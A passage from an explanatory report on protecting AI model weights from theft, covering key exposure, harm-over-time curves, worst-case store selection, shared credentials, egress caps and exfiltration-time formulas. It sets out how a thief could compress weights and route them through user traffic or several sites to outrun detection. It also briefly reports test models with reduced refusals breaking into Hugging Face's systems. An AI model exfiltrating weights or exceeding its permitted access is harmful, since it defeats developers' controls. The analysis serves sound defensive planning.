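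Two days before the NSA's warning, a separate Anthropic announcement added to the confusion by describing a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reported that an independent panel of cryptographers found the attack fell far short of compromising the standards. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

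None of this shows that the encryption of stored weights is broken. Large files normally have symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, and the usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NSA guidance (2024) specifies AES with 256-bit keys for information at every classification level. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* reports that the December advisory lists the same method. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found attacks on reduced versions of AES, which are weaker than the full standard, but OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) recorded no compromise of any system in use.

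The keys may be more exposed than the encrypted files. Before computers exchange data, they often agree on a key using public-key cryptography, which relies on different methods from AES. If an adversary recorded a transfer of encrypted weights between two data centres last year, and the public-key method used for that transfer is later broken, the adversary can recover the key and read the weights even though AES is still sound. No one has publicly reported such a case. A developer could still check how each key reached each site and treat any transfer that relied on an older public-key method as a possible delayed loss.

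### How a stolen model's value and danger change

Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a planner can treat its danger as constant. A stolen model loses its value to a competitor much faster, as the developer releases better models and open-weight models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind.

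A stolen model can also become more dangerous over time, because users get better at drawing out what it can do. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested one open-weight model on hacking exercises from a competition for high school students. With eight hours on a single high-end chip and no outside help, they raised its performance by more than 40% relative to where it began. The exercises were easy, so the result is a poor measure of real-world harm, but it shows that a test on the day of the theft can understate what the thief will be able to do a few months later.

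Stolen weights don't become less capable with age. A model that could help someone build a weapon this year could give the same help in ten years. Over time, though, that person may be able to get equally good help elsewhere, and defenders may prepare for the threat. If other developers keep the dangerous ability out of their public models, the extra harm from the theft may decline slowly, even while the model's commercial value collapses.

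A simple curve shows how much the rate matters. Suppose that a stolen model causes harm at an initial rate of $50 million a month, and that this rate halves every H months. After t months the rate is:

$50 million × 2^(−t/H)

The total harm over all future months is $50 million × H ÷ 0.693, or $866 million if the rate halves every 12 months (H = 12). If the stolen copy is encrypted and the thief can't read it for d months, the harm from those months is avoided and the total is multiplied by 2^(−d/H). A two-year delay would then leave a quarter of the harm, or $216 million.

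The table gives results for three rates of decline, using invented dollar figures. In the third column, users gradually learn to do twice as much harm with the model, closing half of the remaining gap to that level every three months.

| Time for the harm rate to halve | Readable copy | Readable copy that users learn to exploit | Encrypted copy, readable after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $433 million | $721 million | $27 million |
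| 12 months | $866 million | $1,558 million | $216 million |
| 24 months | $1,731 million | $3,270 million | $866 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the planning loss rises fourfold for a readable copy and 32-fold for the encrypted copy. A developer who dismisses the theft of an encrypted file as minor is therefore relying heavily on a guess about how fast models age. The third column shows that better use of a model can partly or wholly cancel the effect of ageing. The loss with learning and a 12-month halving time is nearly as large as the loss without learning and a 24-month halving time.

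The curve suits harms that build up over time, such as fraud or lost sales. It is a poor guide to a single catastrophic attack, which could come in the first month and would then do the same damage whatever the rate of decline. In the worst-case scenario, it is safer to assume no decline until there is evidence that the dangerous ability is widely available or that defences against it work. The curve is more useful for deciding when an old checkpoint no longer needs the strongest protection.

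### Gas, plutonium, keys and weights compared

Of the hazards in the table below, a cryptographic key is most like a set of model weights. A thief can copy either one and leave the original in place, and nobody can prove that the thief has deleted the copy. But the owner of a stolen key can replace it, after which the old key opens only data that the thief has already collected. Replacing stolen weights doesn't disable the thief's copy, because it runs without any further contact with the developer.

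| | Toxic gas | Plutonium | Cryptographic key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | Often tonnes in one vessel | 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity | 32 bytes for a 256-bit key | 0.9 to 3.6 TB for the illustrative model |
| What remains in the store after a loss | Less gas | Less plutonium, though measurement error may hide a small theft | The original key | The original weights |
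| Making another copy | Requires more raw material | Requires a reactor and chemical processing | Almost free | Almost free, apart from storage |
| Proof of recovery | Not possible once the gas has dispersed | Inspectors can weigh what comes back | None, as another copy may exist | None, as another copy may exist |
| Effect of distance | The gas thins until it is harmless | Little, because a thief can carry it | None | None, but a thief needs chips to run the model |
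| Change over time | Usually disperses within hours or days | Negligible over a human lifetime | Useless for new data once the owner replaces it | Commercial value falls within months or years; danger may rise first |
| Best response after a loss | Evacuate or shelter people nearby | Find and recover the material | Replace the key and re-encrypt the data | Warn likely targets, restrict the thief's access to chips and prepare for misuse |

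## Whether the largest single store should set the scenario

A developer could plan for weight theft by finding the largest store, assuming that a thief takes everything in it, and basing the defences and the emergency plan on that loss. This rule is often attributed to chemical safety.

The largest-store rule is simple and easy to check, because an auditor would need only a list of storage systems and their sizes, and two auditors would reach the same answer. A higher planning loss means more expensive security, so a developer that estimates its own planning loss has a reason to estimate low. Under this rule, it could not lower the figure by arguing that its model is harmless or that thieves would probably fail, because the calculation uses neither claim.

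The weakness is that a developer could shrink its largest store without making anyone safer. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file size by three quarters. For the illustrative 1.8-trillion-parameter model, keeping only the 16-bit weights from a full checkpoint shrinks the store from 25.2 TB to 3.6 TB. After either change, a thief could still do almost as much harm with the model.

### Four stores, ranked in different ways

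"Largest" could mean the most bytes, the most models, the most capable model or the highest planning loss. Suppose that a developer has four stores:

- An encrypted archive holds 40 full training checkpoints of last year's model, which had 1.8 trillion parameters.
- The production servers hold 100 copies of the current model, which is the same size, at 4 bits per parameter.
- A research server holds one 16-bit copy of a variant of the current model. Researchers trained it further on hacking tasks and removed its refusals to measure the most it could do.
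- A partner company's server holds 12 small customer-service models, each with 20 billion parameters at 16 bits.

The sizes in the table follow from these descriptions. The planning losses and the ranking by ease of theft are invented.

| Store | Size | Different models | Planning loss | Ease of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1,008 TB | 1, in 40 versions | $300 million | Hardest |
| Production servers | 90 TB | 1 | $600 million | Third easiest |
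| Research server | 3.6 TB | 1 | $900 million | Second easiest |
| Partner's server | 0.48 TB | 12 | $20 million | Easiest |

A planner who counts bytes would choose the archive and prepare for a $300 million loss. One who counts models or looks for the easiest theft would choose the partner's server and prepare for a $20 million loss. One who ranks stores by general capability tests would choose the production servers if the extra training on hacking slightly lowered the variant's other scores. Only a planner who ranks stores by planning loss would choose the research server, which holds less than 0.5% as many bytes as the archive. Similarly, under EPA's air rule, a small vessel can set the worst case if it is hot or badly placed.

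The result does not depend on the archive's age. If the archive held checkpoints of the current model, the latest one might raise the archive's planning loss to $600 million, the same as for the production servers. The other 39, which make up more than 97% of the archive's bytes, would add very little to the harm, because a thief with the best version has little use for the earlier ones.

A thief doesn't have to empty the archive, because the 4-bit weights from one checkpoint would be enough. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that the number of bytes affects how hard a theft is, so counting bytes can direct attention to the store that would be hardest to empty.

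The research server is easier to steal from in this example because more people can read its files. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users full access to the weights. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), however, judge in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Both could be right, since RAND's point concerns people who already have access. The research server's planning loss would be the same even if it were the hardest of the four to steal from.

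### How much a research variant adds

Developers do make models like the one on the research server. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic kept "helpful-only" versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview, without the usual safeguards, and used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was running with reduced refusals for a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier called the unreleased model more capable than Sol. Their file sizes alone would have given a planner little reason to treat them differently.

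Such a variant is a weaker choice for the worst case if it differs only in not refusing requests. A thief can fine-tune refusals out of a stolen model, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the work needed as modest, so stealing a model that already doesn't refuse saves a capable thief some time and money. The difference matters more for an amateur who can run a model but not retrain it, and in the first days after a theft, before defenders have had time to act.

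The extra training on hacking is harder to replace, because the thief would need suitable exercises, computing power and people who know how to use them. If that training accounts for most of the difference between $600 million and $900 million, the research server remains the worst case even when the thief is a state. If the difference comes almost entirely from missing refusals, a planner facing a capable thief should treat the research and production servers as nearly equal.

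Delaney and colleagues also use risk to advise developers which internal systems to report to regulators. They would include a system if it is more capable than the developer's public models, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes dangerous behaviour harder to rule out. If several similar models are in use, they think reporting on the riskiest is enough, provided the developer explains why the argument covers the others. A planner could treat the archive's 40 checkpoints the same way.

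Size is still useful for deciding which developers or models a rule should cover. EPA's air rule uses quantity in this way, and California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training.

### Why the harms of identical copies do not add

The production servers hold 100 copies of one model, but a thief who took all of them could do no more than if they had taken one, because they could make more copies from it almost for free. Multiplying $600 million by 100 would give a planning loss of $60 billion for an event no worse than the theft of a single copy.

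Extra copies instead raise the chance that a theft happens. If each of n stores has a yearly risk p, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten stores at 2% each, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The planning loss is still $600 million, but the expected loss rises from $12 million a year to about $110 million. The 2% is invented, and there is little history from which to estimate a real figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

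The formula applies to stores rather than copies. For 100 independent stores, each with a 2% annual chance of theft, it gives an 87% chance of at least one theft in a given year. That would be a poor estimate for 100 copies in one data centre, where the same administrators, network and guards protect them all. An intruder who can reach one copy can probably reach the rest, so the planner should count the data centre as one store.

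Splitting a chemical stock lowers its worst case, but copying a model to a second, separate data centre leaves the worst case where it was and nearly doubles the chance of it. (Cutting one model into shares, so that no site holds all of it, is a different measure with its own evidence.)

Two thefts of the same model can still do more harm than one. If rival intelligence services each steal a copy and keep it secret, they may use their copies against different targets. The planner should treat the second theft as a separate event with its own probability, rather than as a larger version of the first. If the first thief publishes the weights, the second theft adds almost no harm.

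### When different assets are worth more together

Models' capabilities can overlap, so that stealing two does less harm than the sum of the harms from stealing each alone. A thief who has the research variant gains little from last year's model. But some models complement each other. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* assumes that attackers will combine a weaker model that has no guardrails with a stronger one that refuses harmful requests. It considers users of a developer's service rather than thieves, but someone who stole two such models could also use each for what the other does badly.

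The most important combination is probably weights and research secrets. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work on weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights can be valuable because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with methods two years ahead of a rival's would need about an eighth as much computing power to match the rival's results.

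Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are, in some respects, worth more strategically than any single model. Stolen weights provide an ability that the thief can use at once, whereas stolen insights provide what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply them to one new model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Someone who had stolen it before its publication would have had no finished model, but could have improved every language model they went on to train.

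The value of stolen insights depends heavily on the thief. Using a training method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal group might only be able to sell it, while a state with its own data centres could use it. If that state also had the training code, it could use the optimiser's data in a checkpoint to resume training where the developer stopped. The archive, which looked mild in the four-store example, is therefore more dangerous if the thief also has the code.

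Suppose, again with invented figures, that stealing the training code and research notes alone would do $500 million of harm. Stealing them together with the research variant might do $2 billion, more than the $1.4 billion sum of the separate harms. The thief could use the stolen model immediately and would also have much of what is needed to build its successors, so the usual fall in a stolen model's value would offer less protection.

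The combined harm might be lower, because a state that has the insights and enough chips might train an equally good model by itself, and the stolen weights would then save it only some months. The weights also reveal some of the insights behind them, so the two assets partly overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the harm from particular thefts, and no public measurement settles the question. For the worst plausible thief, a planner should assume that weights and secrets are worth more together until there is evidence against it, because the plan could otherwise omit the larger loss.

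### When one credential opens several stores

A valuable combination matters to a planner only if a thief can obtain all its parts. If each store had an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of losing two particular stores in the same year would be 1 in 2,500. A common-cause failure, such as the theft of an administrator's account that opens both, can make that chance far higher.

Suppose each of the ten stores still has a yearly risk of about 2%, but half a percentage point of that comes from one account that opens all ten and the rest from separate causes. The chance of at least one theft falls from about 18% to 14.5%, because some thefts now happen together, while the chance of losing all ten rises from about 1 in 100 million billion to 1 in 200. A developer with ten identical copies would be slightly better off, since losing ten is no worse than losing one, but one with ten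 different assets would have to plan for a total loss that it could previously have ignored.

Companies outside AI have often had such failures. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, which manages employees' logins for other firms. Through Okta, a hacking group could reach 366 companies. In another case, intruders used one stolen Microsoft key to get into the email accounts of dozens of organisations. RAND's interviewees also described "break glass" access, which lets a few people in technical operations or the legal department open everything in an emergency. If that access includes all the encryption keys, as it sometimes does, encrypting each store under a different key would not keep the stores separate.

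AI developers have similar weak points. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a scenario in which an insider uses compromised credentials to get into a model registry, the catalogue from which a company's systems fetch their models. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI disclosed that many research workloads had shared one credential and concluded that security controls must be independent of one another.

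The same problem affects layers of defence around a single store. RAND's benchmarks include two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through each of four independent layers, the chance of getting through all four is 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance that the intruder obtains an account that bypasses them all, the total chance of a breach is about 1%, roughly a hundred times as high. At SL5, RAND would forbid any alternative way to retrieve keys. This closes the emergency route, but losing a key could then make an encrypted copy permanently unreadable.

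### Centralising copies and separating different assets

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls. It lists this under SL2 and calls it a prerequisite for many other protections, since a security team can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. At SL3, developers should keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, which may include separate copies for training, research and production. Only 20 people should be able to make further copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one.

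The objection that centralising creates one rich target has little force when the copies are identical. A thief who gets into the central system finds everything there, and knowing that may attract more capable thieves. But a thief needs only one copy, so scattering ten copies gives the thief ten chances and lets the worst-defended store determine how hard the theft is. If each of ten separate stores has a 2% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 18%. Moving the copies into one store would reduce that chance as long as the new store's own risk stayed below 18%, so the new store could attract several times as many attacks as any of the old ones and still be an improvement.

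For assets that are worth more together, the objection is much stronger. Take the research variant at $900 million, the training code and notes at $500 million, and the pair at $2 billion. In two independent stores at 2% each, the yearly expected losses are:

- variant alone: 0.02 × 0.98 × $900 million = $17.6 million
- code and notes alone: 0.02 × 0.98 × $500 million = $9.8 million
- both: 0.02 × 0.02 × $2,000 million = $0.8 million

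The total expected loss from the separate stores is about $28 million. With everything in one store at 2% risk, it is $40 million. Better monitoring might reduce that store's risk to 1.4%, which would bring the expected loss back down to $28 million. But one intrusion could then cause a $2 billion loss, compared with at most $900 million if the stores were separate. A planner concerned with the worst case would therefore keep the stores separate, even though combining them might be reasonable for a planner concerned with expected loss.

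RAND's two reports are consistent with this division. Weights are files that a developer can gather on a few servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central principle, giving each person and system access to only part of the whole. At their highest level, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, and each has its own supply chain. This makes research harder, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures were costly but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

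The best policy on this evidence is to centralise copies of the same model and to separate different assets that would be more harmful if stolen together. A developer would still need more than one copy of each model, at least in case a fire destroys one. It could keep the copies in a few well-defended places and give the training code different administrators, keys and suppliers from those used for the weights.

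### The most harmful set within one intrusion's reach

The largest-store rule fails because neither the size of a store nor its walls determine what a thief can take. A better rule is to plan for the most harmful set of assets that one plausible intrusion could reach. If R(i) is everything that intrusion i could reach, and L is the planning loss for that whole set, the planner chooses the intrusion with the highest value of:

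L(R(i))

To apply it, the planner first decides which class of attacker to prepare for, then lists the ways in, such as an administrator's account, a supplier, an employee or a physical site, and traces everything each one gives access to, including keys. The planner then estimates the harm from each set as a whole, counting identical copies once and allowing for combinations.

In the four-store example, suppose that one administrator's account gives access to the archive, the production servers and the research server. Their separate planning losses add up to $1.8 billion, but the models overlap so much that the planning loss for all three together might be $950 million. If the account also gives access to the training code and research notes, the planning loss rises to a little over $2 billion, and the theft of everything the account can reach becomes the scenario. The developer can then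 reduce its worst case by more than half by putting the code and notes under a separate account that the same intruder could not obtain. This would make people safer, which rounding weights to fewer bits would not do.

The approach resembles the Clean Water Act rule, under which connected tanks count together. Military rules for storing explosives likewise base safety distances on the amount that could explode in a single event. Accounts, keys, suppliers and people with access can connect stores of weights, even on different continents.

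The rule is harder to check than a list of file sizes, and a developer could argue that the worst intrusion isn't plausible. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help. EPA already requires the owner of tanks that share piping to show why they should count separately. A developer could likewise have to treat its stores as connected unless it has evidence that they are not. Some of that evidence can come from a test that RAND recommends at SL3, in which an expert outside team gets employee credentials and tries to break in. This could show how much an attacker could reach with one stolen account. The list of file sizes would still be useful for finding stores the developer had forgotten.

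The answer can also change quickly. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models go through many short-lived variants, and that small changes can add up to a much riskier system. They recommend a new risk report within 14 days when a change undermines the previous safety argument, and quarterly reports as a backstop. The EPA gives chemical plants six months to redo their analysis after a major change, which would be too slow for a research server whose contents change every week.

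"One intrusion" is the hardest part to define. A state running a top-priority operation could use several employees, suppliers and stolen accounts over a period of years, and the material it collected would add up, as small thefts of plutonium do. A sensible definition is everything the same thief can take between first getting in and being shut out. How much that is depends partly on how quickly the developer notices. An intruder with a day may get no further than the first store, while one with a year can look for the credentials that open the others.

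## Mathematical models of how fast weights could leave a network

An intruder who reaches a readable copy of the weights still has to get it out. Over a network, the time this takes depends on the copy's size and how much data the intruder can send each day. A developer can estimate that time in advance and lengthen it with an egress cap, which limits how much data per second may leave the protected system.

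### The exfiltration-time formula

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* gives a simple formula for the time. The calculation starts after the break-in. The thief already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but can't carry a drive out of the building, so the data must leave through the connection that delivers answers to users. The time in days is:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

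The chance that the thief finishes before anyone notices is:

(1 − p)^T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text-only service |
|---|---|---|
| T | Days needed to move the whole copy | The result |
| M | Size of the model in bits | 2.88 × 10^13 |
| c | Compression ratio, the size after compression divided by the size before | 1, or 1/32 |
| E | Bits the service sends to each user per day | 240,000 |
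| N | User accounts that the thief controls each day | 200,000 |
| s | Share of the permitted traffic to those accounts that could carry stolen data | 0.1 |
| p | Chance per day that the defenders detect the theft | 0.001 |

The model is the illustrative one from earlier sections, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The value of E is ten pages of text a day at 500 words a page. For N, the paper starts from 100 million daily users and supposes that a thief could control at most 0.2% of them without arousing suspicion. With these values:

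- data moved per day: 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits, or 0.6 gigabytes (GB)
- time at full size: 2.88 × 10^13 ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days
- chance of success at full size: 0.999^6,000, or about 0.2%
- time at c = 1/32: 6,000 ÷ 32 = 187.5 days
- chance of success at c = 1/32: 0.999^187.5, or about 83%

Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size would shrink the file from 3.6 TB to 112.5 GB, leaving half a bit per parameter. The theft would then take six months instead of 16 years, and would probably succeed instead of almost certainly failing. The paper calls this ratio extreme, and only experiments can show how well such a small copy would work.

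### Richer services shorten the time

In the next table, only the kind of output changes, while the number of users and the size of the model stay the same. Each row adds to the one above it: one image a day, then half an hour of voice, then half an hour of video. The paper describes the last row as a hypothetical future service.

| Service | Bits per user per day | Time at full size | Time at c = 1/32 |
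|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and images | 12.24 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day makes the theft 51 times faster, a bigger change than compressing the weights 32-fold. With images, the thief's chance of success is 89% even if the weights are uncompressed, and above 99% if they are compressed. A planner who studied only the weights would miss this, because E depends on what the product team decides the service will offer.

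A developer can avoid some of the increase. The paper suggests physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final images and sound. The language model's servers would then need to send out only text.

### From a theft time to an egress cap

The formula also works in reverse. A planner can choose how long the weights must stay inside and calculate the highest data rate that guarantees it. If D is that time in seconds, the cap in bits per second is:

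B = M × c / D

The shares N and s have dropped out because this version assumes that the thief uses the whole connection. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so holding the illustrative model for a year requires:

- at full size: 2.88 × 10^13 ÷ 31.5 million = 0.91 megabits per second (Mbit/s)
- at c = 1/32: 0.91 ÷ 32 = 0.029 Mbit/s

The first cap allows 9.9 GB a day to leave the network, and the second allows about 0.3 GB. A planner who expects a thief to compress the weights should use the second cap.

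This is a much firmer result than the 6,000 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. The 6,000 days depend on guesses about the thief. Under the paper's assumptions, the text-only service sends its 100 million users 3 TB a day, and the thief gets one part in 5,000 of that. A thief who used all 3 TB a day would have the full-size model in 1.2 days and the compressed copy in 54 minutes.

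Developers have begun to use such limits. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had introduced preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth. According to its report *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company aimed to set limits so low that even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It had not reached that point, and it published no figures for its limits. Anthropic did report that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

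### Can a public service fit under the cap?

By the paper's figures, a text service for 100 million people needs an average of 278 Mbit/s. That is about 300 times the bandwidth cap that would make the full-size model take a year to leave the network, and nearly 10,000 times the equivalent cap for the compressed copy.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) argued that the gap might close for a developer's best model. He reasoned that if a model's output far exceeded its training data, it would usually make sense to spend more on training a better one, which keeps output within a modest multiple of the model's size. In his example, a future model writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the books would fill 10 TB, a tenth of the 100 TB he assumed for the weights.

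The figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got below one bit but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He later found it somewhat less compelling because developers had started to release smaller models. He added that this mattered less than it might seem, because the long reasoning that such models produce before an answer doesn't have to be sent to the user.

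Rinberg and colleagues tested how far a developer could shrink the legitimate traffic. In one method, which reproduces the text exactly, both sides of the boundary hold the same small, less sensitive model. It predicts each next word, and the protected side sends fewer bits when the predictions are better. On real chatbot conversations, this method reduced the text to about 0.18 of its original size, and to about 0.1 after they adapted the small model to each topic. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible brought the ratio to about 0.03 on mathematics and coding problems, though the user then receives a different text.

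In their headline method, the small model drafted an answer and asked the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits crossed the boundary. Among problems that the small model had failed and a larger one had solved, the method fixed 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier benchmarks, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain did not come from the large model's knowledge.

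In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) converts these ratios into time. He estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB, so sending the weights out under a cap set at normal demand would take about a day. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap and extend that to between 5 and 10 days, and rewriting the text concisely would extend it to about 20. The yes-or-no method would extend it to 250 days if it always worked, but it doesn't. One reader estimated that a data centre's daily output and a model's size are each 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

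These estimates leave out the thief's own compression. If the service compresses its output to 0.1 TB a day, a 1 TB model takes ten days to leave, but the 112.5 GB copy of the illustrative model takes just over one day. For a mass-market service, a cap alone gives the defenders between hours and a few weeks. That delay can still be valuable if they can cut the connection within an hour of an alarm.

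Quick responses also require bandwidth. A live voice call at the quality that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes takes 0.128 Mbit/s, so a 0.91 Mbit/s connection could carry seven at a time and a 0.029 Mbit/s connection none. Even for text, demand varies during the day. If the developer sets the cap at average demand, people wait at busy times, but a cap at peak demand leaves spare capacity at night that a thief could use.

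### The hardware limit in the SL5 draft

The cap is easier to apply where the model has few users. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, designed its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly for a laboratory whose models do research inside the company. The standard places the weights and every system that reads them directly in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connection.

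Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", takes its number and title from a NIST catalogue of security controls. The draft's guidance for this control requires hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves the enclave, because software on a compromised server could bypass a limit. Monitoring continues, but the physical limit still bounds the risk if monitoring fails and nobody notices the theft.

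According to the draft, this depends on the protected models being substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the organisation needs other controls. The condition is plausible for an internal laboratory, because the stricter one-year cap allows 0.3 GB a day, or about 100,000 pages of uncompressed text. The organisation can also reduce what has to leave by moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting less capable models outside carry it out.

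The draft gives no number for the cap and lists the specific thresholds as an open question. It tells organisations to set the cap according to the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

A low cap also restricts the developer. At 0.91 Mbit/s, an authorised transfer of the full-size weights would take a year, just as a theft would. The draft therefore requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media and forbids direct network links between enclaves. The draft acknowledges that these rules may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

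### How much depends on the detection rate

The cap doesn't require an estimate of p, but the success probabilities depend heavily on it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* sets p at 0.1% a day and describes that value as highly situational. The table shows the thief's chance of success on the text-only service with p at a tenth of that value and at ten times that value.

| Chance of detection per day | Success at full size (6,000 days) | Success at c = 1/32 (187.5 days) |
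|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 1% | Practically zero | 15% |

There is no published record of weight thefts to guide the choice of row. The paper gives only order-of-magnitude estimates for the other inputs, without probability ranges.

The paper also holds p constant however much data the thief sends, and lists this among its limitations. If the thief doubles the number of accounts, the compressed theft takes 94 days, and with p still at 0.1% the chance of success rises from 83% to 91%. If the extra activity also doubles p, the chance stays at 83%, because half as many days at twice the daily risk gives almost the same total risk. If it quadruples p, the chance falls to 69%. Holding p constant therefore makes a faster theft look safer for the thief than it probably is. The paper also leaves out the chance that defenders notice the computing work needed to compress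 the weights on the compromised servers.

Better checking could also reduce s. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample of a model's answers and compares them with what users received. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper calculates that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being noticed, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. If s fell from 0.1 to 0.005 in the text-only case, the compressed theft would take 3,750 days instead of 187.5, and its chance of success would drop to about 2%.

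The proof holds only if the checking server and the logs are secure and the thief can't predict which answers will be checked. A top-priority state operation might try to break those conditions. The physical cap depends on fewer things that an intruder could change.

### What a cap does not cover

A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, and both the exfiltration-time formula and the verification proof exclude physical theft. The encrypted media in the SL5 draft therefore need their own guards. Greenblatt still counted it as a big win if a cap forced thieves to try physical methods, which are riskier for them. He also pointed out that hackers could leave the weights where they are and run the model unmonitored inside the data centre, which needs very little outgoing bandwidth.

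A limit that looks safe at each site can fail when several sites hold the same model. If ten data centres each have a 0.91 Mbit/s limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in 36.5 days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of a model before anyone can react. Extra copies of the same model increase the thief's bandwidth but not the harm from the theft. The developer should therefore set one total limit for the model and divide it among all the sites that one intrusion could reach.

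The cap gives small files little protection. A model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits is 50 GB and would take five days to copy out at 0.91 Mbit/s. Researchers often store a specialised version of a model as an adapter, a small set of changes to the original weights. Rinberg puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes, and one of 100 megabytes would take 15 minutes. If the thief already has the original model, or the developer published it, the cap hardly protects the specialised version. Training code and encryption keys can be smaller still. In the earlier example of a $2 billion loss, the cap might hold back the weights but let the research secrets out on the first day.

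### Speed and the size of the loss

An egress cap changes when a loss could happen and how likely it is, but not how much harm the complete model could do. In the four-store example, the production servers have a planning loss of $600 million. If a thief is already inside, the expected loss on the text-only figures is about $1.5 million at full size (0.25% of $600 million) and about $500 million at c = 1/32 (83%), but the planning loss is the same in both cases. A planner could drop this scenario only by judging a successful theft implausible, and the 83% chance in the compressed case would not support that judgment.

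Delaying a theft can reduce the harm it causes if the model becomes less dangerous with age. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues divide thefts into three kinds. Fast thefts finish before people can respond. Intermediate thefts take days or weeks, which gives a response team time to act. Slow thefts take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be valuable. On the earlier ageing curve, a one-year delay halves the total harm if the harm rate halves every 12 months.

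After an intrusion, the cap also gives investigators an upper limit on how much data left through that connection. At 0.91 Mbit/s, at most 99 GB can leave in ten days. That is less than 3% of the full-size file but 88% of the 112.5 GB compressed copy, so investigators can't assume the loss was small until they know what form the data left in.

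## Theory and experiments on partial and compressed copies

An attacker could take 99 GB in ten days under the 0.91 Mbit/s cap. This might be exact copies of a few layers, or a degraded version of the whole model at less than half a bit per weight. It could also include something small and complete, such as the final layer or an adapter. A planner has to decide how much of the full planning loss to assume in each case.

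### Three ways that harm could depend on the fraction leaked

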